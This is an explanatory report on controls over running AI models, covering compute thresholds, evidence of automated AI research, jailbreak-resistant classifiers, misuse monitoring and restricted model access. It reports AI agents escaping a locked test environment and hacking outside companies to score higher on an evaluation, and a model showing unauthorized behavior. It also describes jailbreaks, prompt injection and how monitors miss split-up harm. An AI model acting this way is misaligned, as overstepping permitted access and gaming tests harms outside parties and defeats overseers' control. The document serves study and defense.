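# Controls on Running AI Models: Preventing Misuse and Runaway Automated AI Research

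## What running a model involves, and why training rules miss it

Inference is the running of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question, a piece of software or a command to another computer. Training is the earlier process that makes the model. Most AI rules apply to training, usually by imposing extra duties on a developer once the amount of computation used to train a model passes a threshold. Controls on inference govern who may run a trained model, for what purpose and on how much computing power, and who can switch it off. Interest in these controls comes from two worries. The first is that people can use a capable model to do damage, for instance to break into computer systems or make a pathogen. The second is that AI companies now use their models for a good deal of their own research, so each model helps to build a more capable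 successor, perhaps faster than people can oversee.

### One request, from keyboard to data center

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer starts with random weights, runs trillions of text fragments (tokens, each roughly a short word) through the model, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. In post-training, the developer uses feedback from people, other models or automatic checks to adjust the weights further, so that the model answers usefully and solves harder problems. Anyone who has the finished file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

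Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find the mistake in a spreadsheet formula. The app sends the question to a data center, where software checks which account it came from. In many services, a safety classifier, a model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones, then screens the text. The software splits the text into tokens and passes them to a group of chips that hold the model's weights in memory. The chips calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next one. After a few hundred rounds, the user has an answer, and the company usually has a record in its logs.

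With an agent, the loop is longer. Some of the model's output consists of commands, such as opening a file or running a test. Software carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model as new text, and this can go on for hours without human intervention.

Each request takes far less computation than the training run. A common rule of thumb puts inference at two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token, and training at six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its published specifications. By this rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10¹³, so the training run used as much arithmetic as some 44 billion answers. A regulator can hope to notice one enormous job, but billions of small ones are harder to detect.

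### Where a model runs, and who can stop it

The same weights can run in four quite different settings.

| Where the model runs | Who can see the requests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
| A cloud provider's service | The cloud provider, and the developer if their contract allows | Either company, or a government acting through one of them |
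| Inside the developer | The developer's own staff | The developer |
| Hardware owned by someone else | The owner of the hardware | The owner of the hardware |

Events in 2026 showed how much control the first setting gives. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer limited access in tiers, because officials judged its capabilities to be similar to those of the Anthropic models. Orders like these work only while the weights sit on machines controlled by the company or by a cloud provider under contract to it.

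Cloud providers add a second place to intervene. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), a survey of twenty possible inference controls, treats the developer who trains a model, the firm that serves it and the customer who sends the requests as separate parties, any of which may be breaking the rules. Cloud firms could check who their customers are and keep records, as was proposed earlier for training. But training customers are few and large, and they book machines for long stretches, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. A customer can also rent bare chips and load a model of its choice, in which case the provider can cut the power but will not normally see the prompts.

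When a model runs inside the company that developed it, that company decides whether to stop it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. OpenAI gave its own account of what it did next in *Research acceleration*, a post of September 6, 2026. It shut down the service that its training runs depended on, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. In August it confined its strongest model, Astra, to higher-security systems. The computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, and experiments on other models took up about 85%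 of what Astra had lost. So a developer can stop one model quickly, but it will use the freed chips for other work.

The last row of the table covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and stolen weights. In both cases, only whoever is running the model can shut it off.

### Buying capability with inference

For some years the standard way to get a more capable model was to train a bigger one. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI also published a chart showing that o1's score on a hard mathematics test kept rising as it used more computing power on each question, with no change to its weights.

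The extra computing power can be used for longer reasoning, or to put the same question to the model many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty would then have a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. Real attempts tend to fail in the same places, so the formula overstates the chance of success. A person or a program also has to recognize the right answer, so the method works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

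In a team of agents, one copy of a model splits up a job, others do the parts, and still others test the results. Ansari argues that the capability of such a team lies as much in the surrounding software (the tools, the memory, the loops) as in the model, and that no count of training FLOP includes the software's contribution.

How good is the exchange rate? The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites work suggesting that ten times more inference on a task can help as much as three to ten times more pre-training. An earlier version of his analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in powers of ten:

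effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord cautions that gains often level off after a few powers of ten, but he notes that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much computing power as the company's smallest reasoning model. Heavy inference also limits the number of tasks a model can do, because if every task needs a hundred times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many.

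### Inference after training, and inference inside it

Ord's main contribution is to distinguish two uses of the extra inference that have nearly opposite consequences for a regulator. A company can use it in deployment to answer requests, or during training to make the next model better.

If the growth in compute is in deployment, capabilities become expensive to use and so spread more slowly. Stolen weights are also worth less, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. The expense doesn't protect against misuse, though, since someone who wants help with a single biological weapon needs high performance on only a handful of tasks and can afford to spend heavily on each. Oversight also becomes harder, because a big training run works best with its chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many sites and providers. Watching the largest data centers or checking the customers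 of the largest clouds therefore catches less of it.

Inference during training works differently. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. It began with a network that guessed at good moves. The developers amplified the network by letting it search through thousands of continuations before each move, which made its play much stronger but much slower. They then trained the network to produce the moves found by the search immediately. This step is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The improved network guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and by 72 hours it was beating that version 100 games to none. After 40 days the network played at a professional level even without search.

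In October 2025, Ord was unsure whether language models could improve through the same cycle, because most work lacks the clear outcome that a game of Go has. He knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work. If it does work, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. The inference would count as training compute under the European Union's AI Act and would push the model over the Act's threshold, but on Ord's reading the resulting oversight begins only when the company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal work that reads the Act more broadly, as covering internal deployment (a developer's use of its own model inside the company) with narrow exceptions. He adds that nobody has worked out what those duties mean for inference. On either reading, an inspector today would have little basis for checking compliance.

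### What the thresholds count

The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The order has since been revoked, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure, together with a revenue test. According to Ansari's comparison of the EU rule, the American order and the emerging British regime, none of the three addresses inference.

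That is a little too strong for Europe. Ord points out that the code of practice accompanying the EU Act tells developers to consider inference when they assess a model, and that the Act lets its AI Office designate a model as risky based on its capabilities. However, the Act's trigger counts only training.

DeepSeek-R1 was an early example of this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model with open weights in January 2025, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, roughly a third of the European threshold and less than a twenty-eighth of the American one. R1 performed this well partly because DeepSeek had found more efficient ways to train, but a good part of the gain came from the long chains of reasoning it produces when it runs, and neither threshold counts the compute they use. R1 is far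 behind the best models of late 2026, but the thresholds still count compute the same way.

Adding inference to a threshold's total would be difficult because nobody knows, when training ends, how much inference others will later run on the model. Ord argues in an earlier essay that the present rules target dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects, and that a threshold that counted inference would have to cover uses. He suggests instead either a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training equips them to use a lot of inference, or capability tests run with a generous inference budget. Neither Ord nor Ansari would scrap the training thresholds. The most capable models still tend to be the ones with the most training, and they also gain from extra inference, so the thresholds remain a reasonable first filter, although they don't cover what people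 do with a model afterwards.

### The evidence on automated AI research

There is concrete evidence that models can help with misuse. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and clearly outperformed human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

The second harm is runaway automated AI R&D. AI R&D is the research and engineering that makes models more capable or cheaper to train and run. It is automated when AI models do most or all of it, and the cycle is called recursive self-improvement if each model helps build a more capable successor. The fear is partly that dangerous capabilities will arrive before anyone has built defenses, and partly that people will lose track of what goes into the next model. Controls on inference are relevant because an AI researcher runs as inference, for hours,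 inside the company and on the company's chips.

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. One such tool would be a waiting period during which a new model may not do AI research. The signatories went to the government because, they argued, no company can realistically slow down alone. Axios cites two considerations against them, that about 40% of the stock market now depends on AI and that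 people fear handing the lead to China. IFP, which is sympathetic to the letter, observes that it gives no specific justification for its premise that full automation is close.

OpenAI published better evidence in the autumn. Its September post reported that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, agents had worked fewer days than humans. The November 18 sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 35%, up from 13%. The rate varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves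 models to users.

These gains are large for seven months, but they are in carrying out research that people have chosen. Very little of the agents' output in the September data was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed a person to step in at least once.

Completing more tasks does not necessarily mean faster progress. The most direct attempt to measure progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, interviewed about fifteen of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic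 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the estimate as 1.9 times the old rate on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it labels this guess as very uncertain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress attributable to AI, whether the company observes or only expects it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's figures as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

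The doubling is uncertain, because METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate when it analyzed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. IFP notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

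There is also reason to expect research to speed up less than coding, a point raised in the debate over an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant, free code only doubles output. Asking researchers about the speed-up is not much use either. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging such things.

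The sharpest dissent is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which concerns time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR publishes a well-known chart of them, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from its tests of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' records of real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. This is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unattended. It is weaker evidence against acceleration itself, because a model that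 needs frequent correction can still save its users a lot of time, and OpenAI's success rates on real tasks doubled between March and October.

Some acceleration at Anthropic looks likely, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more, and the companies hold the data that would narrow the range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of that judgment in November.

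## Screening customers and requests for misuse

A company that serves a model to customers has several chances to stop a dangerous customer. It can check who the customer is, screen each request and answer, refuse a request or pass it to a weaker model, search its logs afterwards, close the account, and report the case to the authorities or to other companies. The early steps take seconds but use very little information. The company knows much more by the time it takes the later steps, but the damage may already be done.

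### Checking who the customer is

Opening an ordinary chatbot account usually takes an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for a paid plan. A business that builds the model into its own software gets an API key, a long password that the software sends with every request. These details let a provider shut out known offenders and users in blocked countries with little inconvenience to anyone else, but determined users get past such checks. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of propagandists, one apparently in Russia and the other in Iran. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but both groups connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

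Requiring a passport or company registration would not have stopped the extortionists described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. They stole API keys from their victims and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, so the requests carried a real customer's credentials. Misuse can also occur through an honest customer's agent, which may read an email containing hidden instructions and follow them as if its user had written them. This is known as prompt injection.

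Identifying customers is more useful for deciding who should get looser safeguards. Anthropic has a verification program that gives life-science professionals looser biology safeguards, and another for people who defend computer systems. It offers its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards, only to organizations it has vetted. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" to reduce the number of legitimate requests it blocks. Verification involves paperwork and waiting, which is probably hardest for independent researchers, who have no large employer to vouch for them.

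Ansari finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of his twenty inference controls. However, his ratings hold only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities, so they don't apply to a competent intelligence service.

### Safety classifiers and their tests

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field, so someone who has one can get help with a whole project.

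Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes a defense that does not depend on the model's own refusals. The company writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is allowed (college chemistry homework) and what isn't (making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons). It uses these rules to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

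The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public bounty program then found one universal jailbreak.

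*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, built at Anthropic, that uses much less compute. A single "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. Running it on everything would take too much compute, so a simpler check screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe uses about 377,000 FLOP per token for a mid-sized open model. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as much.

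To test each version, they paid outsiders to attack it with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the answer of a model without safeguards on a list of grading criteria. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
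|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. None of them got harmful answers to all eight questions. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of requests to the second stage. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

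The saving in computing power is the firmest of these results. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would turn up three to four vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts are independent, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The size of the fall in refusals depends on what the new system is compared with. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its retuned version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

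The bounty hunters were also not the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. However, a successful jailbreak often makes the model perform worse. Two of the attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

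Tests before the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 had similar results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak. According to Quartz, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers also found none in thousands more hours of testing. Even so, VKTR noted that Anthropic acknowledged that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Long testing without a successful attack is some evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but it can't show that no attack exists.

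### Refusing, or answering with a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system in most cases sends it to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of simply refusing, and tells the user it has done so. This way, a student with an innocent question still gets a decent answer, without giving someone with bad intentions the help that only the strongest model can provide.

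Because a false alarm disrupts the user less this way, Anthropic could set its safeguards to block very broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked rather than delay the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. At launch, the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average. That may be far above the 0.05% of requests in the Sonnet trial, although a session can contain many requests.

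In August Anthropic rewrote the rules to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results or study biology, but Anthropic still advised against using it for professional drug development. Screening biology requests is difficult because useful and dangerous work can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can pass off a dangerous task as this kind of research, so a classifier that lets every real biologist through would also let some attackers through.

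Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current rules, which have some smaller drawbacks. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Customers who reach the model through the API must set up the switch to a weaker model themselves, and until they do, their software gets a refusal. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced anything, including those flagged for biology, so a biologist pays for a harmless question blocked this way. Anthropic says it charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these categories have the fewest false alarms.

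Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning are refused with no substitute answer. Some requests about building advanced AI now also go to a weaker model, and the user is told. At launch, Fable 5 gave degraded answers to such requests, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Telling the user is better for honest customers, who might otherwise rely on a bad answer, but it also lets an attacker know that the classifier has flagged the request.

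### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare, and this limits what even a very good classifier can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles 1 billion requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each alarm, the provider would need nearly 21,000 of them working eight hours a day.

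If the provider sends everything flagged to a second, more careful classifier with the same error rates, that classifier keeps about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 1,000 of the million false ones. One alarm in twelve is then real, and 23 reviewers can handle them all. However, the two stages together miss about ten dangerous requests, up from five with the first stage alone.

This is too optimistic, because it assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Harmless requests reach the second stage because they look dangerous, as a virologist's question about a pathogen might. If the second classifier wrongly flags 5% of these, 50,000 false alarms remain. About one alarm in 550 is then real, and the provider needs more than 1,000 reviewers. It therefore helps to combine classifiers that fail on different requests. Cunningham and colleagues paired a probe with a separate classifier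 partly because they found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than a second separate classifier's did.

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does with the requests it flags. At the 0.05% rate in their trial, a provider with a billion requests a day would refuse 500,000, nearly all of them harmless. Those refusals are a nuisance, but they affect one request in 2,000, and the user can often rephrase the question or use another model. It would be unreasonable to close accounts or call the police over the same flags.

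Test results need the same caution. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. One measure was how often a monitor ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 when a user had split up a harmful task and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on prompt injection, so a provider has good reason to monitor what an agent does as well as what people write to it.

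Pramod and colleagues also report the share of harmful transcripts caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, which is the right approach for rare events. But they allow false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. A provider with 50 million conversations a day could face up to 5 million false alarms a day, so a high catch rate at this setting is weak evidence of how well the same monitor would work in practice.

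### Reading the logs and closing accounts

Providers can get more from weak alarms by adding them up by account. If false alarms were random, a harmless user with 20 requests a day and a 0.1% false-alarm rate per request would have about a one in 5,000 chance of two or more in a day. But a virologist may trigger the same classifier all week for the same innocent reason. A provider can use repeated alarms to decide which accounts to look at, but a person still has to read the requests.

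That requires the provider to keep the messages. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs of its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, even for most business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns may show up only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and what the law requires it to keep.

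Business customers objected because their prompts may contain trade secrets or client files. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it says gives eligible customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The conflict between screening and privacy is hard to avoid because, as Ansari notes, checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not.

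OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, shows what account monitoring can find. A Russian group ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The center's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. A request to write a progress report looks harmless on its own, but together the reports described the operation.

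The Iranian group used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, about fifteen months before the company announced the bans. Investigating a single suspicious detail can also uncover other parts of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how, in August, an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led the company to a fake expert institute with its own index of national "sovereignty".

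Such delays matter more for cyberattacks. Anthropic's September report describes a group, probably tied to Russian intelligence, that used Claude to plan or carry out operations against more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, criminals stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first breaking in. A ban that follows several days of investigation would come too late for that company, though it could still protect later victims.

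A provider can ban an account quickly and easily once it has decided to. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it says are only a subset of its bans in that period. A ban also stops people whom refusals would only slow down. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident. The models refused to write personal attacks, but the group could still make other requests until OpenAI closed its accounts. However, people who lose an account can open another, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation that probably came from Russia. A mistaken ban could also be much worse than a mistaken refusal for a company that has built its product on a model.

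These reports cover only cases that somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them what share of misuse the providers catch. Anthropic also says it picks the most notable and novel cases. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reports. That could mean the stricter safeguards work. It could also mean attackers were content with the older models, or that Fable had not been available for long, since it came out in June and was then offline for several weeks.

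### Harm in pieces, and what providers could share

Most of these defenses work best when the dangerous content is all in one request. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) discusses people who used language models to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as millions of honest applicants do. A classifier that looks at one request at a time can't solve this problem, however much it improves, because no single request contains the evidence of fraud. Brown and colleagues found it more promising to look at a user's past requests and answers together and block the user once there is enough evidence of misuse.

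Monitors also have to raise the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as useful only if it came between the agent's first step toward the harm and the action that completed it. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, and one at message 71 would be too late. By this measure, every monitor they tested did poorly on harm that a user had split up, including those that scored well when timing didn't matter.

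*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that the value of monitoring account histories depends on how much of the linked history the monitor can see. If the requests come from several accounts, the provider has to work out that they belong together. If they go to several companies, no one company has the whole record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work.

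Providers share some of what they find. OpenAI passed information on both October cases to the relevant authorities. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and it published some of its findings on banned accounts in the telecom company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Anthropic also learns of suspicious activity from outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. The police can do things that a provider can't, such as identify the people behind an account and arrest them.

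The least intrusive form of more regular sharing is for a provider to describe a misuse campaign so that others can search their own logs for it. Providers could also exchange details of the accounts they have banned, such as payment information, so that someone banned by one company doesn't move to another. Neither measure would do much to catch a new plan whose parts each look innocent to the provider that sees them. To catch such a plan, providers would have to compare requests that none of them has found clearly suspicious, which means pooling the messages of many harmless people.

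Companies that shared warnings about users would also spread errors. If one company wrongly banned a toxicologist and three others acted on its report, she would lose access to most of the leading models at once, perhaps without learning why. A sharing scheme would need an appeals process and a rule that each company check the evidence itself, but both take time, and an attack may happen first. Companies would also have to comply with laws on reading and sharing users' messages. Even full sharing would miss requests to models that people run on their own hardware, because those requests never reach a provider.

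## Restricting and withdrawing access to the most capable models

Screening applies to people who already have access to a model. The developer first decides who gets that access, and the developer or a government can later withdraw it. In 2026, Anthropic limited one model to a few dozen organizations, the US government forced two others off the market for 18 days, and OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on its unreleased models after they exceeded their limits.

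### Open sale, vetted access or no release

A developer can sell a new model to anyone, offer it only to vetted users, or keep it inside the company.

Selling access to anyone earns the most money and spreads the benefits furthest. The two people who look after a small hospital's computers can use the same model as a large bank to search for security holes. Criminals can use it too, so the developer depends on its safety classifiers to distinguish them from legitimate users.

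Vetted access makes most sense where legitimate users can use a head start to remove the danger. They often can in cybersecurity, because an attacker gains little from finding a flaw after a company has fixed it and its customers have installed the fix. A head start helps less in biology, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The drawback is that the developer decides whose systems get protected first, and it will probably start with big firms it already knows. Employees at any approved organization can also misuse their access, and thieves can steal their passwords.

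Keeping a model inside the company rules out misuse by customers, but defenders can't use it either, and the company usually continues to run it internally. In late September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorized behavior. Such a delay protects customers from an agent that may act without authorization, but does much less to control the same agent in the developer's own data centers, where it would also do AI research.

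OpenAI and Anthropic made different decisions about access to models with similar cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with stronger safeguards. Five months earlier, Anthropic had decided not to sell its comparable model.

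### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said then that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company believed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also believed that developers less committed to safety would soon have similar models, so it wanted defenders to have access first.

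Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source programs for flaws, and to stage attacks on their own defenses. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the flaws reported.

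By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Developers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details, so that it could later prove what it knew in April without telling attackers where to look.

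In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether the model was as big a step as Anthropic suggested. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On balance, this supports the restriction. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender mainly needs to know where the flaw is, so an open sale might well have helped attackers more. Exploits are of some use to defenders too, since they show which flaws to fix first. Seven months is also a rough guide to how long one company's restraint can matter if its competitors stay on the trend.

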